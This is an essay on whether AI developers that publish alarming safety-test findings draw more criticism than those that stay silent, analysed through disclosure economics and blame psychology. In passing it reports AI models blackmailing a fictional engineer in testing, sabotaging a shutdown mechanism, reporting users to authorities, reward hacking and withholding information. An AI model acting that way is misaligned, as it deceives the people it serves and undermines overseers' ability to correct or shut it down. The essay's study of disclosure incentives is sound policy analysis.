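# Whether AI developers that disclose alarming findings are criticized more than those that do not

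## The claim and the comparison that would test it

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually taken to include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They test their models for dangerous abilities and bad behavior, and some publish the results, even when these make their own product look frightening. Some people in AI governance think this openness backfires, because the company that reports an alarming finding is blamed for it while a rival whose model has the same fault says nothing and keeps selling. Others think disclosure helps the company, because governments, researchers and business customers come to trust a developer that reports its own bad news. Both sides have examples, but these prove less than either side thinks, mostly because outsiders rarely know when a developer has kept an alarming finding to itself.

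### What developers test and what they publish

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international statement of research aims, distinguishes between these two kinds of test. Capability tests measure knowledge useful in cyberattacks or in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and skill at manipulating people, doing AI research or acting autonomously. Propensity tests measure how likely the model is to use such abilities. Evaluators tend to find misaligned behavior in propensity tests, which is conduct, such as deception, that the developer did not intend and would not approve.

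Neither kind of test is mature. *The Singapore Consensus* mentions a model that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after release. Current tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability or behavior. So a developer that reports few bad findings may have a safe model or may not have searched thoroughly, and a reader cannot quickly tell which.

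A system card, which some developers call a model card, is a report published with a model that describes how the developer tested it and what the tests found. These cards are now substantial enough for outsiders to study as documents. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares one Anthropic card with four earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google, judging how open and checkable the reporting is rather than the models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, for example, covers pre-release safety tests under the company's own scaling policy, behavior when users break the usage rules, and "reward hacking", where a model games the measure of success without doing the task. For the first time, it also included a detailed alignment assessment, a search for misaligned behavior that included the test in which the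 model blackmailed a fictional engineer.

Developers can choose whether to publish most alarming findings. According to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026), US law has no broad requirement that developers disclose dangerous model behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm. Public companies must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors. In California, AI companies with more than $500 million in revenue must publish their assessments of certain severe risks or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. An alarming test result can easily fall outside both rules. In November 2026, Fischer and Presta wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decided how, when and what to report, although governments were demanding change.

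That leaves a developer three courses: test and publish, test and stay silent, or not test.

A developer can be partly silent, by publishing a card weeks late or saying very little in it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on outside evaluators who work within AI companies, describes a similar range for the evaluators' reviews, from telling the public nothing, to announcing a review's purpose and dates without its findings, to reporting in detail.

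AI developers have a legal reason not to test their systems. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that where no rule requires documentation, companies have a "perverse incentive" to suppress records of danger. They quote standard legal advice against putting hazards in writing, because an engineer's worried email can end up in front of a jury. Test results can be damaging in the same way, and the surest way for a company to avoid having them is not to test.

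Outsiders can't tell whether a company that reports no problem knew of one. In February 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing Chat found that it sometimes became deceptive and aggressive and threatened them. Microsoft patched the problem but, as Casper and colleagues point out, never published a report on it, so the public can't tell what the company knew before launch. A company can also be open in some ways and not others. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic, which publishes long system cards, declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

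### The argument that openness backfires

*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) contains a compact early version of the claim. Two of its twelve authors worked at OpenAI, so the worry came partly from inside the industry. The paper discusses AI incidents, the harms that systems cause once they are in use. Shared records of incidents would help researchers, regulators and users. But a developer that reports its own failures bears the damage to its reputation alone, and it can't trust competitors to report theirs. So each developer holds back, even though all of them might prefer that everyone reported. Avin and colleagues call this "a classic collective action problem". They suggested making reports compulsory or, until then, letting developers report anonymously to a trusted third party.

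Unlike an incident, a finding from a private test usually has no victims or witnesses, so the temptation to keep it quiet ought to be stronger. People began seriously applying the argument to test findings in May 2025, after Anthropic published the Opus 4 card. *Claude 4 You* (2025), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collected the reactions. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, complained that people online were punishing Anthropic for releasing full safety tests, and predicted that "now more labs will hide results". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks AI companies are on course to kill everyone and seldom defends them, urged critics not to attack voluntary warnings and to criticize OpenAI instead for not finding or not reporting the same thing. He wrote that this "trains OpenAI to look harder, instead of training Anthropic to shut up". David Manheim imagined that only one car company publicly counted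 the people its cars killed or injured. He said it would look extremely unsafe but would also have the clearest incentive to reduce the number.

By 2026, policy papers were treating the penalty as a working assumption. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that developers may hold back stress-test results that point to weak safeguards. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that companies may be more willing to let evaluators in if less is published. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted safe harbors (legal protection for those who report) because liability discourages disclosure. These arguments are plausible, but they are based on reasoning about incentives and don't measure the penalty for disclosure.

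### The argument that candor pays

Avin and colleagues made this case too, in the same paper. They wanted ways for outsiders to check a developer's conduct, so that developers could earn trust if they deserved it, and they expected that trust to guide users, employees, investors, courts and regulators. They cited cybersecurity as a precedent. Software vendors and outside security researchers began as antagonists, but vendors later started paying bounties for reported flaws, which helped raise trust in the companies that took the practice seriously.

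They also distinguish trust in a product, which rests on competence and reliability, from trust in people, which also rests on motives and integrity. This distinction helps the candor side a good deal, because one published flaw can lower a reader's trust in the model and raise it in the company. Something like this happened with the Opus 4 card, where Anthropic admitted that it had accidentally left out a training dataset and that this was partly why early versions of the model had been far too willing to follow harmful instructions. thezvi wrote that the episode on net raised his trust.

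The commercial version of the argument is that companies that stay silent lose customers. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, argued that hiding pre-release problems would breed mistrust and slow adoption. Michael Gerstenhaber, a product lead at Anthropic, told her that the company shares its safety standards to put pressure on every lab, a "race to the top". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called Anthropic's reporting very helpful to researchers making models safer at other labs. His praise supports the commercial argument less than it seems to, because the benefit he describes goes to Anthropic's competitors, which raises the collective action problem again.

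Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the race to the top in a reply to a critic, which thezvi reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). He lists the company's lengthy reports and model cards among the steps that were very costly to it commercially. The best-known advocate of candor therefore agrees that it has a commercial cost, though he says the cost is worth bearing. He is hardly a neutral witness, because saying that good conduct was expensive also makes his company look sincere.

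### Three claims that can come apart

People who say that developers suffer for being open usually mean three things at once:

1. A published finding draws more criticism than the same finding would have drawn unpublished.
2. The developer that publishes ends up worse off overall.
3. Other developers therefore disclose less.

Publishing an alarming finding leaves a developer worse off if the disclosure penalty is larger than the disclosure benefit. The penalty is the extra criticism, lost business or official pressure that follows from publishing, and the benefit is the extra trust, business or influence. A company could face a week of hostile headlines and still benefit overall because a regulator now believes what it says. Conversely, a finding deep in a long model card might attract no press and later be used as evidence in a lawsuit, leaving the company worse off despite hardly any public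 criticism.

Whether other developers disclose alarming findings depends partly on how they weigh the criticism against the trust gained, and critical headlines are much easier to see than trust. Rivals could stop disclosing because of a penalty that is smaller than it looks. They could also keep publishing despite a real penalty, because a law requires it or because they expect the findings to leak.

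Goldman thought the backlash over Opus 4 would probably make other companies less forthcoming, and she noted that Google and OpenAI had already been slow with their own cards. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its card weeks later, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a card. Both gaps came before the Opus 4 backlash in late May, so they aren't evidence that the backlash made companies disclose less.

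### Why a count of complaints proves nothing alone

Anthropic publishes the most unflattering findings, so a tally of hostile articles would probably put it at the top. But much of the criticism counted would have little to do with disclosure. Nathan Calvin, the critic Amodei was answering, had listed nine complaints against Anthropic, including an in-house chip team, $500 billion in computing deals and a draft bill that would override state laws. At most two of the nine concern something the company reported about its own models.

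Critics can also object to the conduct a document reveals. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the system card disclosed new safeguards related to frontier language-model development. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a piece in the newsletter Interconnects, calls this the damaging part of the safety story. Fortune (2026) quotes a former Anthropic team leader, Behnam Neyshabur, who said that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific progress. He objected to the policy, and would presumably have done so however he learned of it. Yudkowsky made the same distinction in 2025, saying it was fair to attack Anthropic for building a more powerful model but foolish to attack it for reporting what the model did.

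Testing the claim requires a similar developer that had a similar problem but did not disclose it. Similar problems seem easy to find. According to thezvi, within days of the Opus 4 system card, a developer named Theo got OpenAI's o4-mini to report a user to the authorities, as Opus had done in testing, after about 15 minutes. Theo then got the same behavior from xAI's Grok 3 mini. These were informal trials posted on social media, and the prompts may not have matched Anthropic's. Still, they suggest that the companies differed mainly in whether they had published the behavior.

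Developers that don't disclose alarming findings are harder to study than those that do, because their cases become visible only if an outsider or the developer itself reveals the information later. The research firm Palisade, for example, reported that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. In a case of late disclosure by the developer, HN's *OpenAI se snaží mírnit obavy z umělé inteligence* (2026), from a Czech business newspaper, reports that OpenAI disclosed six incidents from the previous six months, including cases of models withholding information from users, and conceded that its reporting had been less systematic and less frequent than it should have been.

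Outsiders can study only the hidden findings that later came out, which skews any comparison with disclosed ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten developers each hide a problem and three are found out. Each of those three draws twice the criticism that an open developer would have drawn, so anyone who studies only them will conclude that hiding doubles the criticism. But the other seven draw none, so the average across all ten is 0.6 times what an open developer would have drawn. Whether hiding reduces criticism therefore depends on how often hidden findings come out, and nobody outside the companies can observe that exposure probability directly.

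### Other causes of the same outcome

Even well-matched developers will differ in ways other than disclosure that affect how people treat them. These confounders can make disclosure appear to attract more or less criticism than it does.

Size inflates the apparent penalty, because big companies attract critics whatever they publish. Amodei says something would be wrong if a company as large as Anthropic didn't face harsh criticism practically every day. Model quality tends to hide the penalty. Customers may dislike what a card reports and buy anyway because the model is the best available, so sales can stay healthy even if the disclosure did harm. Fortune noted that, during the Fable 5 row, Mollick passed over the restrictions and wrote about how well the model performed.

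Politics is the most troublesome of the three for Anthropic. The company backed California's AI safety law, supported export controls on chips to China and clashed with the US defense department in February 2026. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, traces the six months from a 19,000-word warning essay to what she describes as a White House shutdown. The system cards may or may not have contributed to officials' hostility in that period. The political difference between Anthropic and OpenAI has since narrowed somewhat. Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, reports that the leaders of both companies called for tighter guardrails on the same day in November.

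The confounding is present even in a single customer's reasons. In the 2025 thread that thezvi reproduces, one user conceded that OpenAI's models might well behave the same way, then wrote, "I only KNOW about Anthropic, hence my decision to avoid them." This is a very clear statement of the disclosure penalty. But when another commenter replied that the behavior was a test result and that the user knew of it only because Anthropic had been thorough, the user said he would like to believe that but was skeptical because of Anthropic's record of restricting its models.

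## Why a developer may gain by staying silent or not testing

Economists studied this problem decades before AI chatbots were sold. They usually considered a firm that knows how good or dangerous its product is and chooses what to reveal to customers who don't know. Early theorists predicted that firms would end up disclosing, because customers would take silence as a sign of bad news. Economists call this result unraveling. Much of the later work explains why firms keep quiet anyway, and most of the explanations fit AI developers fairly well.

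### Why silence should collapse

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated the argument with boxes of apples, and Paul Milgrom published a similar result the same year. Suppose a monopolist sells the boxes. Buyers can tell from a box's size that it holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may withhold information but can't lie. If the label is blank, buyers can infer that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have printed "at least three" and charged more. Similarly, "at least six" must mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have claimed seven. Buyers therefore assume the lowest number consistent with the label, and the seller, expecting this, prints the true number.

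The reasoning works for a group of AI developers too. Suppose each has run the same safety test and has a score, v, between 0 (very alarming) and 1 (spotless), with every score equally likely. The numbers in this and the other worked examples are illustrative. Outsiders can't see unpublished scores, so they judge every silent developer by the average score of the silent ones. If nobody publishes, that average is 0.5, and every developer with a score above 0.5 does better by publishing. The silent ones then have scores between 0 and 0.5 and their average drops to 0.25, so everyone above 0.25 publishes. The average falls to 0.125 and keeps halving until only a developer with the worst possible score has nothing to gain by publishing.

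In this example, a developer with a poor score of 0.3 publishes because silence would make it look even worse. If this unraveling worked for AI, developers would publish alarming findings even if no law required it and they were not especially honest, and the companies that stayed silent would get most of the criticism.

Grossman deliberately chose a hard case for his argument, a seller with no competitors and no repeat buyers, and so no reputation to protect. But the argument also requires that publishing cost almost nothing, that buyers can check the claim afterwards, and that they know the seller has the information. He contrasts a box of oranges, which anyone can count, with a doctor's research on ulcers, which a patient might need four years of medical school to appreciate. A finding about how much a model helps with virology is closer to the ulcer research.

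### When no results look the same as bad results

In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye dropped the assumption that everyone knows the firm has information. A company might then be silent because it has nothing to disclose, and that possibility is enough to stop the unraveling.

Let q be the probability that a developer has results, so that 1 − q is the probability that it has none. Suppose that developers with results publish any score of at least t and keep quiet about anything lower. Two groups are then silent. Developers without results make up 1 − q of the total, and their average score would be 0.5, because nothing sets them apart from developers in general. Developers hiding a score below t make up q × t of the total, and their average is t/2. Outsiders can't separate the groups, so they value silence at the average of both:

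S = [(1 − q)/2 + q·t²/2] / [(1 − q) + q·t]

A developer whose score is exactly t gets the same value either way, so S = t. Multiplying both sides by twice the denominator gives:

(1 − q) + q·t² = 2t(1 − q) + 2q·t²

which rearranges to (1 − q)(1 − 2t) = q·t². Adding (1 − q)t² to both sides turns the left side into a perfect square:

(1 − q)(1 − t)² = t²

Taking square roots and solving for t gives:

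t = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q))

| Chance that a developer has results (q) | Lowest score it will publish (t) | Share of developers that stay silent | Share of silent developers hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

When 90% of developers have results (q = 0.9), outsiders rate a silent developer at only 0.24, correctly suspecting that about two in three silent developers are hiding something. But they can't tell which ones, so a silent developer with a score of 0.02 also gets 0.24. The worse the finding, the more a developer gains by staying silent. Even when 99% of developers have results, the worst 9% of scores, which the public would most want to see, stay hidden.

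Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, built the same mechanism into a model of firms that sell hazardous products. They write that firms with bad results "can effectively ride on the coattails" of firms that know nothing, which hurts the firms that know nothing. In the example above, a developer that really has no results deserves 0.5 but gets 0.24. It would benefit from proving that it has nothing to hide, but Polinsky and Shavell assume that it can't, because a hired auditor could not detect results that a firm was hiding.

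For a frontier developer, q depends on the kind of finding. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published protocols for monitoring dangers in their models. If one of them released a new model and said nothing about biological weapons, readers would reasonably assume that it had a result and didn't like it. But in early 2025 few readers would have thought to ask whether a model had blackmailed a fictional engineer. Outsiders' estimate of q for that finding was low, so silence would have done the developer almost no harm. Unraveling therefore works worst for the strange findings that make headlines. It should work better after the first developer publishes one, because people then know to ask the others.

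### What publicity costs

Robert Verrecchia had already shown in 1983 that unraveling also stops if disclosure itself lowers the discloser's payoff. Suppose everyone knows that every developer has results, and publishing lowers a developer's payoff by 0.1 on the same scale, whatever its score. A developer at the threshold gets t − 0.1 by publishing and t/2 by staying silent. These are equal at t = 0.2, so the bottom fifth of scores stay hidden.

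Both obstacles can operate at once. With q = 0.9 and a publicity cost of 0.1, the condition at the threshold becomes t − 0.1 = S. Substituting the expression for S and simplifying gives:

0.9t² + 0.02t − 0.12 = 0

The positive solution is about 0.35, so developers now hide 35% of their results, compared with 24% when publicity carried no penalty. Outsiders also rate every silent developer slightly higher than before, at 0.25, because the silent group now includes companies with middling results that wanted to avoid publicity.

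Some developers would still gain by staying silent even if publishing good results carried no penalty. The threshold for publishing depends only on the penalty faced by a developer who is indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so it would still be 0.35 if scores above 0.5 could be published without penalty. The disclosure penalty is thought to work in roughly this way, with hostile headlines for alarming findings and little reaction to reassuring ones.

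Some reasons for staying silent are better than avoiding bad press. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons an AI company might not publish safety research. Research on how models resist attack could help attackers, competitors could copy safety methods that also make models more capable, and writing a paper takes time. Outsiders often can't tell whether a developer has a good reason for not publishing, which helps developers that have a bad one.

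### People are less suspicious than the theory needs

Unraveling requires an audience that treats silence as bad news. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a simple laboratory game. A sender with private information decided whether to disclose it, and a receiver then chose an action. In theory, receivers should assume the worst about anything a sender holds back, so senders should disclose nearly everything.

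The senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers weren't skeptical enough about what they hadn't been told, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback.

The condition about feedback matters a lot for AI because an AI company's customers may never find out what its silence concealed, and so may not learn to distrust it. But the laboratory result comes from players in a simple game. Government evaluators and corporate security teams can ask a developer direct questions and refuse to proceed without answers, so I expect the result to describe them less well than it describes the general public.

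Developers can gain from the public's credulity even if experts are harder to fool. In the earlier case, where every developer has results and publishing is free, suppose that a share n of the audience reads nothing into silence and rates it 0.5, while everyone else reasons as Grossman's buyers do. Developers then hide scores below t = n/(1 + n). If a fifth of the audience is credulous, they hide the worst 17% of scores, and if half is, they hide the worst 33%. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, a theoretical paper on product safety, similarly concludes that a small fraction of naively optimistic shoppers, who always buy as if the product were very safe, raises profits on both safer and less safe products and weakens the incentive to disclose.

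### The break-even rule

A developer that already has an alarming finding faces a simpler choice. If it publishes, it suffers the disclosure penalty, C, and gains the disclosure benefit, B, so the net cost is C − B. If it hides the finding, it pays nothing unless the finding comes out. Call the exposure probability p and the full cost of getting caught K. K includes the criticism that the finding would have drawn anyway as well as the extra anger about the concealment. Hiding then costs p × K on average, and silence is cheaper when:

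p < (C − B)/K

Suppose, again purely for illustration, that C = 10, B = 2 and K = 40. Publishing brings a net loss of 8, so staying silent is better for the developer only if the chance of exposure is below 8/40, or 20%. The average loss from silence is 4 if that chance is 10%, and 12 if it is 30%.

Modest changes in the inputs shift the limit a lot. If the benefit of candor rises from 2 to 6, the limit falls to 10%, and if the benefit reaches 10, silence is never better for the developer. If getting caught does no more harm than publishing would have (K = 10), silence is better up to an 80% chance of exposure. If the public has lost interest by the time a finding leaks, so that K is only 5, the developer does better by hiding it even if exposure is certain.

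Under the rule, the argument over unraveling is about the size of B. Part of B is avoiding any punishment that outsiders impose for silence. B is very large with Grossman's buyers and small with the credulous receivers in the experiment by Jin and colleagues.

The exposure probability p depends on the finding. Outsiders can test a public model for the same behavior, as Palisade did with OpenAI's o3. A finding about a model that the company never released is much less likely to become public, because it comes out only through an employee, a business partner or a court. So p is probably highest for faults in popular products and lowest for events inside the company.

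A scandal about a hidden finding doesn't show that hiding it was a mistake for the company. If a company hides ten findings and each has an independent 5% chance of coming out, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. Hiding each finding was still its better choice, since 5% is well under the 20% limit in the example.

### When it pays not to look

Outsiders can't tell a developer that hasn't tested its model from one that tested it and hid the result. If hidden results could never come out, testing would be the better policy, ignoring its cost, because a developer could publish good results and hide bad ones without looking worse than if it hadn't tested.

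In the example with q = 0.9 and free publicity, a developer that doesn't test gets 0.24. A developer that tests gets its score if the score is above 0.24 and gets 0.24 otherwise, which averages about 0.53. The test is therefore worth about 0.29 to the developer. The freedom to hide results is part of what makes testing attractive, even though it looks bad from outside.

A duty to publish removes that freedom. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, called it paradoxical that a seller will test and disclose unless disclosure is mandatory. If developers obey the duty, a silent developer must be one that hasn't tested, so outsiders rate it at the average of 0.5. A developer that tests must publish whatever it finds, so its score also averages 0.5. Testing therefore doesn't raise its expected score, and any testing cost is a reason not to test.

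Polinsky and Shavell find a milder version. In their model, a test still has some value under a duty to publish, because a firm that knows its risk can set a better price. But that value is always lower than under voluntary disclosure, because the firm can no longer hide a bad result and customers no longer penalize it for having no result to show. So fewer firms test.

Not testing has an advantage over hiding a bad result only if hidden results can come out, meaning that p is above zero. A developer that tests and hides a bad result expects to lose p × K, a loss it would have avoided by not testing. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can sometimes discover what a firm knows, because it can compel testimony under oath and issue subpoenas backed by criminal penalties. The possibility of a leak or a private lawsuit has the same effect on the incentive. Casper and colleagues' worry that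 companies will avoid making records of danger therefore depends on the chance that someone else will obtain those records.

If bad news is likely enough, a developer can do better by not testing than by testing, whether it would publish the results or hide them. Suppose a thorough search has an 80% chance of finding something alarming, and the developer then loses 8 units whether it publishes or hides the finding. Good news in the other 20% of cases would have to be worth 32 units to make the search worthwhile. This is a problem for AI because the harder a developer looks for misaligned behavior, the more likely it is to find some.

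Developers do have other reasons to test. Delaney and colleagues mention that tests let companies satisfy regulators and credibly claim that their systems are safe, and that tests sometimes teach engineers how to make models more capable. An undetected fault can also hurt customers, and the developer will be blamed even if it didn't know about the fault. A frontier company that did no safety testing would also lack a lot of useful information about its own product.

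An easy test is a more tempting option. Delaney and colleagues warn that companies may design evaluations that look rigorous but are easy to pass, since a failure could hurt their reputation. Hiring outside evaluators only partly solves this, because companies may prefer those with easier tests. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, studied sellers who choose both the test and whether to publish the result, and concluded that simple pass/fail tests would probably dominate. A developer that reports only that its model stayed below a danger threshold is publishing a pass/fail result, so readers can't tell how close the model came to the threshold.

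In principle, a government could solve the problem by requiring the tests as well as the publication, and Polinsky and Shavell agree that a state that could regulate testing perfectly should also require disclosure. In practice, regulators know too little to specify the right tests. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for 30 minutes of flame but not for toxic smoke. Regulators will also struggle to specify tests for AI models, because testers still argue about what to measure. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better for society, and they couldn't find a simple condition that separates the cases.

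### How well AI developers fit the theory

The assumption that firms don't lie fits AI developers fairly well. Leaving information out is much easier than publishing an invented test score, which would risk fraud claims and require the company's own researchers to keep quiet.

Grossman's apple example is misleading here. Everyone in the shop can see a blank label, but a system card reports many results, and a reader can't see that the developer left one out. The card's length may even make the reader less suspicious. So any developer, including Anthropic, can benefit from a reputation for openness while staying silent about a particular finding.

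To keep the analysis simple, Polinsky and Shavell also assume that each firm makes a different product. Otherwise, one firm's disclosure would also reveal something about its competitors' products. Frontier models are similar enough that this happens all the time. If one company's model deceives its testers, a sensible reader should worry more about other companies' models too. The penalty would then fall on the whole industry, and the company that published would lose little ground to its rivals. But the public often blames only the company it has heard about, as the user who avoided Anthropic did, even when the finding also tells them something about its competitors.

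The assumption that no auditor can establish what a firm knows may be getting weaker. Evaluators who work inside an AI company could see which tests it ran and whether any results are missing from the card. If they were free to report this publicly, outsiders could tell a developer with no results from one with bad results, and Dye's obstacle to unraveling would shrink. If the company controls what they say, the obstacle remains unchanged.

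### Liability for what a developer has written down

Liability law affects every term in the break-even rule. Polinsky and Shavell compare negligence, under which a firm pays for harm only if it took too little care, with strict liability, under which it pays however careful it was. In their model, firms under negligence take enough care to avoid paying, so their incentives to test and disclose are the same as with no liability. Under strict liability, customers expect compensation, so they don't care what the tests found, and bad news doesn't reduce sales. If customers can also prevent accidents by being careful, the firm wants to publish even its worst findings, because it then has fewer accidents to pay for.

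AI developers are far from that second case. Courts have not settled who pays when a model causes harm, and the victims, of a cyberattack for example, may never have been the developer's customers.

The negligence analysis also leaves out any duty to warn people about the product and considers only care in making it. Yet company lawyers most fear liability for failing to warn. Polinsky and Shavell cite lawsuits over drugs, medical devices, cars and tobacco in which companies faced liability for failing to disclose. In such a case, an internal test result is evidence that the company knew of the risk.

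A company that hid a finding is in the worst position before a jury, because it knew about the danger and didn't warn anyone. A company that published has also documented its knowledge, and a plaintiff can ask why it released the model anyway, but at least it gave a warning. A company that never tested has no such document, but courts can still hold a manufacturer responsible for dangers that it should have discovered. Liability for documented knowledge therefore discourages hiding findings, but whether it encourages publishing or not testing depends largely on how strictly courts apply that rule.

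Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* wanted a safe harbor, which would reduce the penalty for publishing. They also pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators. In the illustrative numbers, legal protection that cut the penalty for publishing from 10 to 6 would lower the break-even exposure probability from 20% to 10%. Doubling the penalty for getting caught, from 40 to 80, would also lower it to 10%, but would give developers another reason not to run the test.

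## How people judge those who reveal bad news: evidence from outside AI

Applying the break-even rule requires real values for the penalty and the benefit of disclosure, but there are few AI cases, and nearly all are confounded. Psychologists have run controlled experiments on closely related questions, and hospitals and aviation regulators have long experience of handling admitted mistakes. This evidence shows that people often object more to someone who investigates a problem than to someone who ignores it, but are kinder to someone who confesses than to someone who gets caught. These findings are compatible because they compare candor with different alternatives.

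### Blame for acting and blame for noticing

Omission bias is people's tendency to judge a harmful act more harshly than a failure to act that does the same harm. In 1991 Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron gave students a story about a tennis player who knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a restaurant's salad dressing. In one ending he recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing when his opponent orders it unprompted. The opponent falls ill either way, as the player hoped, but many students thought that recommending the dressing was worse.

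In a 2022 meta-analysis, Yeung, Yay and Feldman pooled 21 samples from this research and estimated an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. The effect was stronger when people assigned blame than when they made their own decisions. The estimate is rough (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77), and there were some signs that journals had favored positive results.

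A developer that keeps an alarming finding quiet resembles the player who says nothing. If users are later harmed because nobody warned them, the public will probably judge the developer less harshly than if it had misled those users outright. This leniency has limits, because a company that releases a faulty model has acted, whether or not it discloses the fault, and if it tells a customer it found nothing, it has lied. People may also expect a manufacturer to speak up where they would excuse a bystander for staying silent.

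Omission bias explains why people judge silence leniently, but not why they would blame a company for publishing. Jai Dhyani's essay "The Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics" offers an explanation. *Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics*, by jimrandomh on the LessWrong forum, summarizes the idea that anyone who interacts with a problem in any way can be blamed for it. The name is a joke about quantum mechanics, where observing a particle changes it. *The Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics vs Quantifying Sacred Values* (2022) retells Dhyani's first example. In 2010, New York put some homeless people into an assistance program and tracked others outside it as a control group. Critics accused the city of using its most vulnerable people as guinea pigs. The city would presumably have avoided this accusation if it had helped nobody and tracked nobody.

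Yudkowsky's complaint about the critics of Opus 4 is similar, since he thought they were attacking the company that had looked for problems. But Dhyani's essay is a set of anecdotes chosen because people were outraged, so it leaves out studies of homelessness that drew no comment.

### Objecting to a test of two acceptable policies

Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid this selection problem in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*. They ran 16 studies with 5,873 people, covering nine domains that included medicine, self-driving cars and poverty relief. Each participant read about one decision and rated how appropriate it was, from 1 to 5.

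In the opening study, 413 participants read about a hospital director who wants to reduce deadly infections from catheters. Some read that he would print safety precautions on the back of doctors' ID badges, and others that he would put them on posters. A third group read that he would run an experiment, randomly assigning patients to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster. The average score was 3.93 for the badge, 4.35 for the poster and 2.74 for the experiment. The experiment scored 0.94 standard deviations below the badge and 1.32 below the poster, although it exposed patients only to measures that participants accepted.

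The effect was smaller in later runs of the same scenario and outside medicine. It averaged 0.44 standard deviations in six of seven further domains and was negligible in the seventh, basic income. For self-driving cars, 12% of participants objected to one design, 19% to the other, and 28% to a comparison of the two. When Meyer and colleagues gave healthcare providers two medical scenarios, the effects were 0.86 and 0.87, about as large as among the public despite the providers' expertise.

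In the four experiments where the researchers sorted participants' explanations of their ratings, 24% of those who read about a test complained of "playing with lives", guinea pigs or experimentation generally. Only one of the 791 people who read about an untested policy made such a complaint, though the policy carried the same risks. Others assumed that experts already knew, or should know, what works. Meyer and colleagues suggest that people trust experts to know best and lose some of that trust when an expert runs a test, because the expert is admitting uncertainty. That explanation fits system cards better than the guinea-pig complaint does. Most safety tests on AI models involve no members of the public, and the engineer in the blackmail test was fictional, but a company that publishes a long card is admitting that it had to find out how its own product behaves.

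Meyer and colleagues also warn that policymakers who expect objections may skip the evaluation or carry it out in secret. An AI developer has the same two alternatives to openness.

### The dispute over these experiments

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) disputed the result almost immediately in *Experimentation Aversion*, arguing that comparing averages can show an aversion to experiments where none exists. Suppose that 30% of diners can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts. A dairy dessert or a peanut dessert alone draws objections from 30% of diners, but an experiment that serves one or the other at random draws them from 60%, even if nobody minds experiments. The fair comparison is between the experiment and each person's less preferred policy. Meyer's participants had each rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues estimated the rating of the less preferred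 policy by pairing ratings from different people. In the seven scenarios they reanalyzed, the experiments averaged 3.48 and the less preferred policy 3.44, so the aversion disappeared.

They criticized the design of the remaining two scenarios. A director who knows about both badges and posters but gives each patient only one seems to be withholding a precaution that might save a life. A doctor who randomizes his patients' blood pressure drugs reveals that he doesn't know which drug is better, and he may be breaking the law. On this view, people object to the policies or to the extra information in the experiment's description.

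This is less reassuring for developers than for policymakers. If people react badly to what a test reveals rather than to testing itself, a company that describes its tests in detail still gives them more to object to than one that simply launches.

In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) had 1,955 people rate two policies and a test comparing them. In four of five scenarios, participants rated the test below even their own less preferred policy, by 0.24 to 0.39 standard deviations. In the self-driving car scenario, they rated it higher. About a quarter objected to the test but to neither policy. But when participants ranked the three options, 44% put the test last and 37% put it first, so people seem more divided about testing than opposed to it.

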